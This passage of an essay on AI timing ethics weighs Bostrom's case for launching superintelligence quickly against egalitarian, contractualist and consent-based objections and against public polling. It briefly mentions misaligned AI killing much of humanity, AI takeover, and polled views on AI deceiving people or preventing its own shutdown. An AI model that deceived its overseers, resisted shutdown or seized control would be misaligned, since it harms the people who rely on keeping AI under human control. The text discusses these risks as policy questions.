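Economists call the ex ante idea the *ex ante Pareto principle*. It requires choosing an option that gives every person higher expected well-being than any alternative. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, argue that the principle sometimes fails. In their example, two children will go blind without treatment, and a stranger can make them only one of two medicines. The first leaves both children with poor sight, worth 0.8 on a scale where perfect sight is worth 1. The second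 gives one child perfect sight and the other very poor sight, worth 0.65, and nobody can tell which child will get perfect sight.

The risky medicine gives each child an average of 0.825, so a guardian who cared only about Adam would choose it, as would a guardian who cared only about Bill. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve say Teresa should choose the other medicine. The risky one would leave one child much worse off than the other, and if she knew which child, she would rightly protect that child. She already knows she would do this whichever child it was, so not knowing which one shouldn't change her choice.

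By the same reasoning, an egalitarian would reject the launch that is certain to kill 97% of people, because she would refuse it if she knew who would die, whoever the survivors were. But Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve say that their argument doesn't apply when everyone gains or loses together. Bostrom's gamble is such a case. Teresa would want a launch if she knew it would succeed, and wouldn't if she knew it would kill everyone. Since she can't know which will happen, she has to weigh the chances. An ex post egalitarian can therefore reject the reader's deal and still accept Bostrom's.

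This helps Bostrom most if a failed launch would kill everybody, which he thinks is far from certain. He writes that, on his assumptions, the highest tolerable probability of *misaligned* superintelligence could plausibly be 100%. Suppose such an AI were certain to kill half of humanity and the other half went on to live for 1,400 years. The average person could then expect 700 years instead of 40, so the launch would easily pass the life-expectancy test. But four billion people would be certain to die, and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's argument is about gambles of this kind.

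### Justifying a launch to each person

A related debate concerns *contractualism*, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's moral theory. On this view, an action is right only if you could justify it to every person, and many small complaints can't add up to outweigh one person's serious complaint. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) gives the example of Ann, who has a fatal illness. A contractualist would save her life even if that left any number of people with mild headaches.

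According to *So severe and close restraint*, an essay on contractualism and cost-benefit analysis, most contractualists let harms to different people add up when the harms are serious enough to compare. When lives are at stake, they could therefore ignore the extra income of people who are already comfortable, which would weaken the argument from abundance. They might not be able to ignore the benefit of escaping extreme poverty.

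When nobody knows who will be hurt, contractualists disagree about what counts as a complaint. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the ex ante answer, that a complaint depends on a person's prospects. In his main example, a virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. About a thousand children will die if the doctors use the second vaccine, so a contractualist who judges by results will choose the first. Frick chooses the second, because any parent who cared only about her own child would choose it. The doctors could tell every family, including the bereaved, that they had given that child the best prospects.

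If the choice is between launching AI now and never launching it, Frick's reasoning supports a launch. At a 10% risk of catastrophe, everyone's life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 1,260, so the builders could tell each person that they had acted in that person's interest.

The implications of his view are much less clear when people can also choose to wait. In the Fast and Slow example, waiting cuts an 80-year-old American's chance of living to see the cures by 49 percentage points, while not waiting cuts a 20-year-old's by only five. If complaints can't be added together, the old person's complaint outweighs the young people's, however many of them there are.

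In a more extreme case, suppose a patient will certainly die this year, and another year of safety work would cut the risk that a launch ends in catastrophe from 50% to 45%. Launching now gives the patient a 50% chance of a very long life instead of none. Waiting improves everybody else's chances by about five percentage points, which would save some 400 million lives on average. A strict ex ante contractualist has to side with the patient. Frick accepts that his theory "goes too far" in cases like this and thinks other principles, including concern for the number of lives lost, must then take precedence. Francis, who criticises both the ex ante and the ex post views, also argues that it can be right to prevent a small risk of serious harm to a great many people instead of certain harm to a few.

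Rüger's main objection to Frick is that, on his view, ignorance makes too much difference. In Rüger's example, a villain has locked 26 people in glass boxes and makes you choose where he shoots. If he fires at the one box with ordinary glass, the person inside will die. If he fires at the other 25, whose glass is thicker, the people inside will be permanently disfigured. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, a contractualist will save her. But if the boxes are opaque, each hostage has better prospects if the villain shoots at the weak box, so Frick's view implies that you should let him kill whoever is in it. Rüger can't see why hiding the hostages should change what you ought to do.

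Something similar could happen with a launch that might kill only some people. It could improve everyone's prospects as long as nobody knew who would die. If better forecasts then showed that most of the victims would be in a few countries near likely targets of a war over AI, the justification would fail for those countries, even though the death toll was the same.

Judging policies by their results also raises a problem, because nearly every public policy will kill somebody. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes a dilemma in which contractualists who count actual outcomes can't easily justify ordinary public risks, while those who count only expected outcomes seem to end up doing cost-benefit analysis. Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live with.

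For AI, the answers depend on the facts as follows.

| Facts | Judging by prospects | Judging by results |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now or never, and a failure kills everyone | For a launch, at nearly any risk below 97% | No objection from inequality, so it depends on the chances |
| Launch now or never, and it is certain to kill a random part of humanity | The same as above | Against, if those who end up worst off get enough extra weight |
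| Launch now or in ten years | For speed, if the strongest single complaint decides, because the old lose most by waiting | People die either way, so the numbers and the chances decide |
| Launch now or never, and the cures never reach some countries | Against, because people there face the danger and get nothing | Against, if those people's complaints decide |

### A lottery and a shared fate

People who share a fate have no reason to envy each other, but the losers of a lottery may wonder why they lost instead of someone else. Some philosophers think giving everyone an equal chance makes the outcome less unfair. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve leave that question open, but they point out that once someone has lost, the chance they had is worth nothing to them. On either view, choosing the surviving 3% at random would be fairer than choosing the richest 3%.

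A shared fate is worse in other ways. If a lottery killed only some people, the survivors could bury the dead, look after the orphans and punish whoever was responsible. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* notes that people often justify risky activities such as driving partly by the compensation that victims receive. If a launch killed everyone, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. Any compensation would have to come in advance, for example as free health care or a yearly payment while the systems were being built. AI companies could offer this now, and it would benefit people even if they never saw the cures.

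Those who die during a delay can't receive compensation either, although their families can.

### Who risks as much and gains less

A total catastrophe would kill everyone alive, but people would not all gain equally from a success. Children, who can't vote, have the most years of ordinary life to lose and, as the last section showed, the most time to wait.

People who don't want to live for centuries would gain much less. About 87% of insured 20-year-old Americans will reach retirement at 67 without a launch, and about 3% of 20-year-olds would still die before then at the death rates Bostrom expects after a successful one. So, if the choice is now or never, a 20-year-old who wants only to reach 67 should refuse a launch when the extinction risk is above roughly 10%, far below the limit for someone who wants all 1,400 years.

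This person could refuse the treatment, but he would still bear the risk of launching superintelligence. Someone who longs to live for a thousand years has the reverse problem, since she can't get the treatment without a launch that endangers her neighbours. A dangerous experimental drug is different because one patient can take it while another refuses.

People who are content with their lives are in a similar position. They may be happy to live longer, but more wealth would do little for them, and they would be risking a life they like.

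Some countries have no influence over the decision. A failed launch in California would kill people in Malawi on the same day, but the benefits of a successful one might take decades to reach them. Bostrom acknowledges that the citizens of a leading country might gain more, and that people who took part in a successful launch might win disproportionate "profits and glory". He leaves these questions out of his paper because they concern who builds AI and how, more than when. But they also affect the timing. If a Malawian will get the cures twenty years after an American, the balance of risk and benefit is worse for her, and she might reasonably want the builders to spend a few more years making the launch safer and arranging to share the benefits.

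### Asking people first

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, asks you to imagine sitting in a taxi with your two closest relatives as a drawbridge begins to rise. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing all four of you. You would say no. Häggström compares this with the decision Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, faced about whether to release the AI model GPT-5 in August 2025. He grants that GPT-5 could do far more good than saving five minutes, but points out that the possible loss was also far greater, that nobody knew its probability, and that the taxi driver asked the passengers, while Altman did not ask the people who would bear the risk.

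The taxi analogy leaves out people who are already dying. To include them, we could add a front-seat passenger who is having a heart attack, with the hospital across the canal. Jumping the bridge would no longer be insane, but the driver would still have to ask the people in the back, and the patient couldn't consent on their behalf.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that the most risk he would accept is 2%, a limit he calls his "Faust parameter". Häggström won't name his own limit, but says it is well below the present risk, which he puts in double digits. He also warns against applying such a limit to one product at a time. If every new model carried a 2% chance of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

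Häggström doesn't think everyone must agree. In medicine, *informed consent* means that a patient who understands the risks can refuse treatment. If each of eight billion people had that right over AI, one refusal would stop its development, and the same rule would have stopped most of the projects that made the world rich. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks it is wrong to speak of informed consent when individuals can't opt out, and Häggström concludes that the medical concept doesn't fit. He instead wants collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, and he says we have had nothing like this.

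In his 2026 essay against Bostrom, Häggström sets a more definite standard, the agreement of "a solid majority of the world's population". Roughly three in ten people are under 18, so if this meant 60% of everyone alive and only adults could vote, about 86% of adults would have to say yes. He presumably means a majority of adults, and someone would have to represent children. Billions of people also live in countries without free elections, where a government's agreement would be poor evidence that its people agree.

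Voters would also have to understand what they were agreeing to, and a majority vote could be misleading even if everyone in the majority was sensible. Suppose Ann thinks the extinction risk is 1% and that success would bring 20 extra years of life, while Bob thinks the risk is 60% and that success would bring 1,400. Each expects to gain from a launch, so both vote for it. But if Bob is right about the risk and Ann is right about the benefit, a launch would cut their remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 24. Economists call this *spurious unanimity*, because the voters agree on the choice only because they disagree about the facts.

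Bostrom's calculations can't replace a vote, because at most they show that people would have good reason to agree. Häggström thinks that if you asked ordinary people what risk of dying in 2030 they would take for a chance of living to 1,000, most would find the question crazy. He regards launching anyway, on the grounds that they are confused about their own interests, as a kind of paternalism. Even if they are confused, a good response is to explain the choice and ask again.

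### Risks that medicine and law allow

In an emergency, doctors operate on unconscious patients without their consent because the patients would presumably want it, and parents consent for their children. The rules for experiments are stricter. The Nuremberg Code, which came out of the 1947 trial of Nazi doctors, makes voluntary consent essential and rules out any experiment that researchers have reason to think will kill or disable someone, except perhaps where the doctors are subjects too.

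Launching the first superintelligence would be more like an experiment than an emergency operation, because nobody has done it before. Researchers can limit the danger of an untested vaccine by starting with a few dozen volunteers, but they can't test a superintelligence without putting everyone else at risk too.

The law lets people endanger others without their consent, within limits, as drivers and chemical plants do every day. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, treats a one-in-10,000 chance of death per year as about the most that an industrial site should impose on a member of the public. A 10% extinction risk is about as large as the risk of death from living next to such a site for a thousand years. This limit would be too strict for AI if launching it could also save the lives of the people it endangers, which a chemical plant doesn't do. But a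 risk of 10% or more is still far above anything regulators normally let a private company impose.

### People who die waiting did not agree either

Supporters of faster development can also demand consent, because nobody has asked the people who would die during a delay whether they accept it. If a majority votes for a ten-year delay, an 80-year-old who voted against it will probably die because of other people's caution.

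This serious reply shows that waiting isn't a neutral option and needs a defence too, but it doesn't make the two cases equal. A company that declines to launch leaves the 80-year-old facing a death it did nothing to cause, whereas a company whose AI kills her grandson has killed him. Most people, and most legal systems, treat killing as harder to justify than failing to save. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve make the related point that, on a plausible view, autonomy requires us to defer to people's wishes only about choices they have a right to make. The 80-year-old has a right to gamble with her own life, but it's hard to see how she could have a right to gamble with her grandson's.

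A government ban is harder to defend in this way than a company's own decision to wait, because the government would stop willing developers from helping willing patients. It would be more like a regulator keeping an experimental drug from dying people. But regulators do keep drugs from patients when the drugs could harm others, as with antibiotics that breed resistant bacteria.

Someone who counts only outcomes won't care about the difference between killing and failing to save. They will add up the deaths on each side, and consent will matter to them only if asking people leads to better decisions.

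### The people who decide for others

At present the decision belongs mostly to a few companies. Bostrom thinks a pause just before full deployment may be up to "company leaders or policymakers", and he notes that some people have personal reasons to want speed, such as glory, profit or influence.

Häggström doubts that the leaders of AI companies are unaware of the danger. Altman has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". In 2023 Amodei put the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 25%, and both men signed that year's public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. If Amodei's estimate referred only to extinction, the expected death toll would be 0.8 to 2 billion people.

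Häggström suggests several reasons why AI developers carry on. They may believe that somebody else will build the technology if they don't, or that humanity will be safer if their company gets there before its rivals. They may be overconfident about solving alignment in time, and they face ordinary commercial pressure. The belief about rivals is the hardest to dismiss, because one company stopping might change the risk very little. But if every company reasons like this, they all go ahead, including those that would have preferred a general halt. Häggström compares this to always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma and says that explaining the behaviour doesn't excuse it.

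He finds a precedent in the first test of an atomic bomb, in July 1945. Some physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Colleagues who studied this thought it very unlikely, though their report, dated 1946, still called further work "highly desirable". The public knew nothing about the risk. The comparison is fair about consent, but it makes the AI companies' risk-taking look better justified than it is, because the physicists had calculations showing that the danger was remote and no AI company has anything comparable for superintelligence.

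The leaders would die with everyone else in a total catastrophe, so they share the risk, like the doctors in the Nuremberg exception. This is some evidence that they are sincere, but weaker evidence that the gamble is good for other people, because a successful launch would bring the leaders fame and enormous wealth as well as the cures. A schoolteacher in Malawi who is content with her life would be accepting the same chance of death for a much smaller benefit.

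## Do people alive today want faster AI?

Bostrom's case for speed is based on what is good for people alive today. If most of them want AI to come more slowly, someone who argues for speed on their behalf has to explain why they are wrong. They might be wrong about the facts, for example if they overestimate the danger or don't know how many deaths AI could prevent, and evidence can correct that. Or they might know the facts and misjudge what is good for them, which is much harder to show.

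### What people tell pollsters

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast, according to two 2026 polls. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right, 2% thought it was too slow and 16% weren't sure. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked a similar question in late September. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% answered "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow".

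Between the two polls, AI agents hacked several real organisations and the heads of leading AI companies called for a slower pace, yet the majority hardly changed. That majority also predates this year's news. In a 2023 YouGov survey of 1,001 people for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, 72% of American voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*.

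These questions were about AI in general, and many respondents were probably thinking of chatbots, jobs or data centres. The most detailed poll on superintelligence came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on it. The firm Bryson Gillette ran the poll online with 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025 (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). Respondents read a definition of "superhuman AI" as systems far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, and read that supporters promise enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% thought nobody should ever develop it, and another 34% would allow it only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. Only 5% wanted it "as quickly as possible",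 according to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025).

The Future of Life Institute published these results alongside an open letter calling for a prohibition. In *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He could have reached that figure only by counting everyone who didn't choose "as quickly as possible", including the tenth or so who would let companies build superhuman AI through their normal business processes and the people who had no clear view.

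But the sponsor's aims don't explain the main result. Pew, which doesn't campaign on AI, found even fewer people who wanted faster development. *my hobby running deranged surveys*, a LessWrong post, reports informal American polls in which 6% thought building superintelligent AI would be a good idea and 75% thought it would be a bad one. Its writer is keen on living forever and might have hoped for a different answer.

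### How the question changes the answer

The size of the majority depends on the alternative pollsters offer. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* describes a December 2025 survey of 1,001 registered voters, who were asked to choose between careful development and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports an Axios and Harris poll on whether companies should get AI right even if that meant slower progress. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) covers a September survey of 2,064 adults by the research firm Public First for POLITICO, on whether to pause AI development or carry on.

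| Poll | Cautious answer | Share | Faster answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 63% | Too slowly | 2% |
| AP and NORC, September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 64% | Too slow | 8% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop it carefully | about 80% | Advance rapidly | about 20% |
| Axios and Harris, 2025 | Get it right, even if slower | 77% | Advance rapidly, despite errors | 23% |
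| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | Never build superhuman AI, or only once it is safe | 64% | As quickly as possible | 5% |
| Public First for POLITICO, September 2026 | Pause development | 48% | Continue | 31% |

Nearly everyone supports "careful" AI development in the abstract, but fewer than half of the people in the POLITICO poll supported a pause, which is a specific policy with drawbacks. Those who wanted development to continue didn't necessarily want it to go faster. In the two polls with a direct question about speed, very few people thought AI was moving too slowly.

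Answers change even more when a question names a downside of caution. The POLITICO poll also asked whether it would be acceptable for the United States to fall behind other countries in AI if that made the systems safer. According to Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the Russian state news agency, 43% said yes, and 37% would take the risk to keep the lead. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans think the country must develop AI faster than China but also want development to slow down.

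Adding detail to a survey question doesn't always change the answers so much. When the AI Policy Institute also asked a longer version of its 2023 question, support for speeding up AI rose from 8% to 15% while support for slowing down stayed at 72%, according to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*.

### Outside the United States

Americans are only about 4% of the people now alive, and polls on the pace of AI are much rarer elsewhere. Public First also surveyed Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain, reaching 12,407 people across the six countries. *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом*, on the Russian news site 72news.ru, gives 50.8% for Britain, 50.2% for Canada, 48.3% for France, 47.7% for the United States and 45.1% for Germany. These are probably the shares in favour of a pause, because the American figure matches the 48% who wanted one,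 though the site describes them as the shares worried about uncontrolled development. Spaniards were the least worried, with 39.8% in favour of continuing.

Official surveys in Europe mostly cover topics other than how fast AI should be developed. In a Eurobarometer survey on AI and work, which the European Commission published in 2025, more than 60% of respondents viewed robots and AI at work positively, and 84% thought AI needed careful management to protect privacy and keep workplaces transparent. The British government's regular survey of attitudes to data and AI focuses on trust and everyday uses. Neither is good evidence of what people think about superintelligence.

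People in Asia are often more positive about AI than people in the West. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, using polls by the research company Ipsos, reported that 83% of people in China, 80% in Indonesia and 77% in Thailand thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands. Ipsos surveys people online, so its respondents in poorer countries tend to be better educated and more urban than the general population. People can also like AI products without wanting superintelligence soon. Still, Asia has far more people than the West, and a worldwide vote on the pace of AI could go differently from an American one.

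### Age, income and self-interest

If people answered out of self-interest, their answers should vary widely by age. By Bostrom's formula, with an extinction risk of 20% today, an average American aged 80 should want AI launched immediately, while a 20-year-old should want to wait 23 years.

The polls disagree about which age group is more cautious. In the AP-NORC survey, younger people were more cautious, as predicted, with 70% of people under 30 and 60% of those aged 60 and over saying AI was moving too fast (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*). Fox News also found that voters under 30 leaned towards a slower pace and those over 65 towards a faster one, but the reverse held in another of its polls, about the *use* of AI (Fox News, *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*). In the Axios-Harris poll, 91% of baby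 boomers preferred slower progress, compared with 74% of Generation Z and 63% of millennials. In the superintelligence poll, 45% of the people who opposed development under current conditions were 55 or older. CBS News concluded that views on AI don't closely follow age.

Even where young people are more cautious, their longer life expectancy may not be the reason. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seven in ten Americans expect AI to cut jobs, and that Generation Z is the most pessimistic about this. A 22-year-old who can't find a first job has a reason to want slower AI that is unrelated to life expectancy.

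Differences by income don't fit Bostrom's prediction either, at least within the United States. He expects poorer people to have more reason to hurry. In Bryson Gillette's results, an immediate pause until safety is proven was the second most popular approach among households with less than $50,000 a year, but wasn't in the top three for either richer group. This doesn't seem to be because poorer people expect the rich to take the gains, since Fox News found that 37% of voters earning less than $50,000 thought AI would widen the income gap, compared with 49% of other voters. The warmer attitudes in Indonesia and Thailand fit Bostrom's prediction better.

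These patterns suggest that few people base their answer on their own chances of living to see the cures. Their answers could still be right for them. In the POLITICO poll, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. An average American under about 74 who put the risk at 20% and accepted Bostrom's formula, which assumes 1,400 years of life after a safe launch, would want to wait. Under the same formula, if the risk were only 1%, Americans over about 35 would want a launch at once.

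Whether waiting is in most adults' own interests depends on how dangerous a launch would be and how much safer it would become with time. Anyone who thinks the public has misjudged its interests has to show that the danger is smaller than people believe or that waiting would do little to reduce it. Experts disagree about both questions, and polls can't settle them.

### Have people heard about the cures?

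Pollsters don't usually mention that 62 million people die each year, or that AI might prevent most of these deaths. Perhaps people would want faster AI if pollsters told them this.

Many Americans already expect medical benefits, though. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025) reports that in October 2025, 60% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to help solve problems like curing cancer and stopping climate change. A CBS News (2026) survey in May found that 71% thought AI companies were trying to encourage scientific and medical advances, although 78% thought the companies were trying to give themselves more power. In September, people still hoped for medical breakthroughs but also wanted to slow AI down, as before.

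The Future of Life Institute's poll included the largest medical benefit, "ending disease, aging, and death". Of the respondents, 58% called it a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 22% called it a bad one. A larger share, 83%, called "curing diseases" a good reason to develop AI that only matches human experts. Most respondents still opposed development under current conditions after rating both benefits and several risks. But they weren't told how many people die while they wait, or how likely they themselves were to live to see the cures.

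Some respondents may have misunderstood the questions. About 23% said that the potential extinction of humanity was a *bad* reason not to develop superhuman AI. A few of them may think extinction is impossible, and others probably misread the double negative.

It is also unclear whether knowing more about AI would make people want it faster. Bryson Gillette tested how much respondents knew about what AI can already do. Of the highest scorers, 72% opposed building superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49% of the lowest scorers. But the test included questions about whether AI can deceive people or act to prevent its own shutdown, so scores partly reflected whether people had heard alarming news about AI. People who described themselves as having advanced or expert knowledge were among the most likely to support unrestricted development, at 46%. Among people who work in AI,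 support was 52%. Both groups may know more about AI, but people who work in it also earn their living from it.

### Would people want to live for centuries?

The value of speed depends heavily on people living very long lives after a successful launch, so it matters whether they want to. In a 2013 Pew survey of about 2,000 American adults, 38% said they would want medical treatments that slowed ageing and let the average person live to at least 120, and 56% said they would not. The median respondent wanted to live to 90.

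*my hobby running deranged surveys* reports a very different 2025 result. When asked whether they would choose to live for ever if they could stay young and perfectly healthy, and could change their minds later if they got bored, 66% of respondents said yes, 14% said no and 20% weren't sure. The poll used an online service that the post doesn't name and had a few hundred respondents per question, so the exact numbers are less reliable than Pew's.

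The difference in wording probably matters more than the twelve years between the surveys. People answering Pew's question could have pictured an extra thirty years in a nursing home, whereas the later question ruled out illness and let people opt out. Commenters on the post compared some academic surveys whose results also varied widely, and the one closest to 66% had guaranteed physical and mental health. Bostrom's model assumes that people would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and they could presumably refuse treatment, so the later question is a fairer test of his assumption. But it didn't mention the risks of getting there.

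Wanting a long life for yourself is different from wanting society to pursue it. When the same writer asked whether technology to greatly extend healthy youthful life should be a top priority for humanity, 35% said yes and 35% said no. The writer also asked people to assume that overpopulation and inequality, the most common worries, had been solved, but this changed almost nobody's answer about living for ever.

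People were surprisingly unenthusiastic about wealth too. Only 51% thought the world would be better if everyone could work on whatever they liked, as much as they liked, and still live well while robots did the rest. When the question replaced the robots with magic, 38% did. Asked whether it would be good if everyone made ten times as much money after inflation, 39% said yes and 19% said no. Commenters suggested that people distrust offers that sound too good to be true, get meaning from needing to work, or assume that nobody gains if everyone gets richer. If the answers are sincere, the models' estimates of the value of abundance are too high for a large part of the public, since a tenfold income could leave many people feeling no better off. But respondents who think the question is silly may say no to almost anything, so lowering the estimates much on this evidence would be rash.

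The writer's polls show that most people would accept eternal youth, but three quarters reject superintelligence. A supporter of faster AI can say that people want eternal youth but don't understand that they need superintelligence to get it. They might instead understand this and think the downsides are too great, or hope that ordinary medicine will provide eternal youth.

### How much danger would people accept?

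Kruger's *Should we build ASI* asks website visitors to vote on a scenario in which experts offer a 90% chance of a utopia where all diseases are curable and everyone is richer than the richest person today, and a 10% chance that everybody on Earth dies. The experts will build the system only if a majority votes yes. Because visitors choose whether to take part, even a large vote wouldn't show what the public thinks. The question also leaves out the option that most supporters of a pause prefer, waiting until the risk is lower than 10%. No large representative survey seems to have asked people how much extinction risk they would accept for a given benefit.

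Without a survey, people have guessed how much extinction risk the public would accept to avoid a year's delay in AI. Under Barnett's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter thought common sense would accept about 0.1%, and Barnett thought the figure was closer to 1%. A third participant doubted that any government would knowingly take a 0.1% risk for this, and suggested 0.01%. Someone who counts only the lives of people now alive would accept about 0.76%. Barnett's guess is close to that, while the other two imply that the public cares a great deal about something besides those lives.

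The first commenter's explanation was that people don't think death is so bad after a reasonably long and healthy life, and that they care more about their children growing up and life going on for at least a few generations. He guessed that people would say the death of a child or young adult matters five to ten times as much as failing to extend an old person's life to 130. He disagreed with this attitude but thought his own view was irrelevant to what most people want.

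He also pointed out that people may answer differently depending on which option seems like the default. Refusing to add a 0.1% risk to get AI a year sooner is the same choice as accepting a year's delay to remove a 0.1% risk. But people who would refuse the extra risk might also refuse the delay, so a survey would have to ask the question both ways.

#### Do people care whether anyone comes after them?

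Stefan Schubert and colleagues (2019) asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most participants thought the difference between the first two was greater than the difference between the last two. This suggests that people see extinction mainly as a very large number of deaths, as presentists do. But about three quarters thought extinction was uniquely bad when told that humanity, if it survived, would have a long future better than the present in every way, which is the kind of future supporters of AI promise.

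Lucius Caviola and colleagues (2022) tested Narveson's slogan more directly, in nine experiments with 5,776 participants. Participants thought it was good to create happy people, rather than neutral, and bad to create unhappy ones. This is a problem for presentists who want to defer to the moral opinions of living people, because many living people aren't presentists. The experiments don't show how much these participants would sacrifice for people who don't exist yet, which matters more for the timing of AI.

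### Judging people by what they do

People can state opinions without acting on them, so economists often prefer to study *revealed preferences*, the wishes that people's choices imply. Barnett argues from these that the public is much closer to a person-affecting view than what people say about the future suggests. Societies spend enormous sums on health care and medical research and very little on preventing extinction. Governments run up large debts, households save little, and birth rates are falling almost everywhere. He doesn't claim that any of these facts is proof, but he thinks that together they show that society is concerned mostly with people already alive.

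The first commenter replied that the same method implies people don't care much about dying of old age, because they invest even less in research against ageing than in preventing catastrophes, and many don't bother with habits that would add years to their lives. Barnett answered that medicine fights ageing without calling it that. Campaigns against smoking, for example, slowed damage to people's bodies, and much medical research is about the diseases of old people. He predicted that if somebody proved a treatment for ageing worked, most people would pay a lot for it and want governments to subsidise it. The commenter partly agreed.

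Barnett's prediction is plausible, and it fits the 66% who would choose eternal youth. But his evidence about how much people care about the future is weaker than it looks. Unlike a heart operation, a lower risk of extinction benefits eight billion people besides the person who pays for it, so we should expect people to spend too little on it even if they care. Debt is compatible with concern for grandchildren if you expect them to be richer than you. Low birth rates partly reflect the cost of housing and child care, and many people have fewer children than they would like.

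Inferring what people want from their spending can also support caution. The commenter noted that societies spend heavily on preserving their present governments. The world's military budgets were about $2.7 trillion in 2024, and an AI takeover would be the loss of control that armies exist to prevent. If spending reflects what people want, they strongly want to avoid losing power to a foreign ruler, and it would be odd to assume they would mind less if the ruler were a machine.

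People's use of AI also seems to contradict their opinions of it. In the December poll by Fox News, 48% of voters used AI at least monthly, six points more than in June, while 63% were extremely or very worried about it, seven points more than two years earlier. But one person who stops using a chatbot loses a useful tool without slowing AI development, so a person can sensibly use AI and still want it developed more slowly.

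### Can people be wrong about their own good?

Suppose better surveys confirmed that most people want slower AI even after hearing about the deaths. Whether faster AI could still be better for them depends on what well-being is. If only the quality and length of experience matter, a person can reject something that would be very good for her. If well-being includes getting what you want, her considered opposition to superintelligence is itself a reason to think a launch would be bad for her in one way, even if she survives it.

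Kulveit's example was the wish to live in a world one understands. Bostrom replied that AI could help by giving better explanations and perhaps by improving our minds. He added that most people already don't understand how most devices work, and that even highly educated people don't understand the basic laws of the universe. This is a good answer for someone who wants to know how things work, but people may also want humans to keep making the important decisions, and better explanations wouldn't ensure that. About eight in ten Americans told AP and NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. In the superintelligence poll, 65% called the replacement of human decision-making a good reason not to develop superintelligence.

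Bostrom's models take few such preferences into account. Häggström complains that they mostly measure how pleasant our lives would be, and says it would be hard to learn people's real preferences and include them in such a model. Overriding those preferences for people's own good would be paternalism. Häggström doesn't dogmatically oppose all paternalism, but he rejects a kind that would accept a 95% chance of killing everyone in order to give people radical life extension. In Bostrom's comparison between launching now and never launching, a launch at that risk would still raise average life expectancy if success brought 1,400 years of life.

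Launching superintelligence against the public's wishes, for the public's own good, is harder to defend than ordinary paternalism. Seat belt laws protect people from a danger they were willing to run, whereas a launch would expose them to a danger they had refused, for a benefit that someone else thinks they should want more. John Stuart Mill, who opposed most paternalism, allowed that you could seize a man about to step on to an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, since he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely risky, Mill thought you should warn him and let him decide. There is time to warn people that they will probably die of old age without a breakthrough, and most already know this.

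The majority's present answers shouldn't necessarily decide the matter either, because respondents spend only a few seconds on each question and most surveys ask about AI in general. A better test would bring together a representative group from many countries for several days, as citizens' assemblies do, and let them question researchers who disagree about AI's risks and medical benefits. They could then choose between launch dates, with estimates of the deaths and danger for each. If they chose a later date than Bostrom's model recommends, their reasons would show whether they value something the model leaves out or simply think the risk is higher.

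## Which policies would serve people alive today?

An assembly that chose a launch date would still have to choose a policy for meeting it, and the present-people case for acceleration fits several. A government could speed up development by subsidising AI companies or scrapping rules that slow them down. It could decline to pause and leave the pace to competition. It could let companies reach AGI quickly and then hold the system back for a few months of testing. Or it could spend far more on safety without delaying anything. People who cite the 62 million deaths a year often switch between these policies as if the deaths supported them all equally.

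Speeding up AI serves people alive today only if it saves more of them than the added extinction risk would be expected to kill. Getting cures a year sooner would save at most 0.76% of them, so speeding up by a year must not raise the extinction risk by more than about 0.76 percentage points. For a company that launches a month earlier, the limit is about 0.06 points. Declining to pause is easier to defend than speeding up, because someone can wish that nobody were rushing and still expect a government to run a pause badly. Safety spending doesn't require weighing lives saved against added risk, because it doesn't delay cures.

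### Spending without waiting

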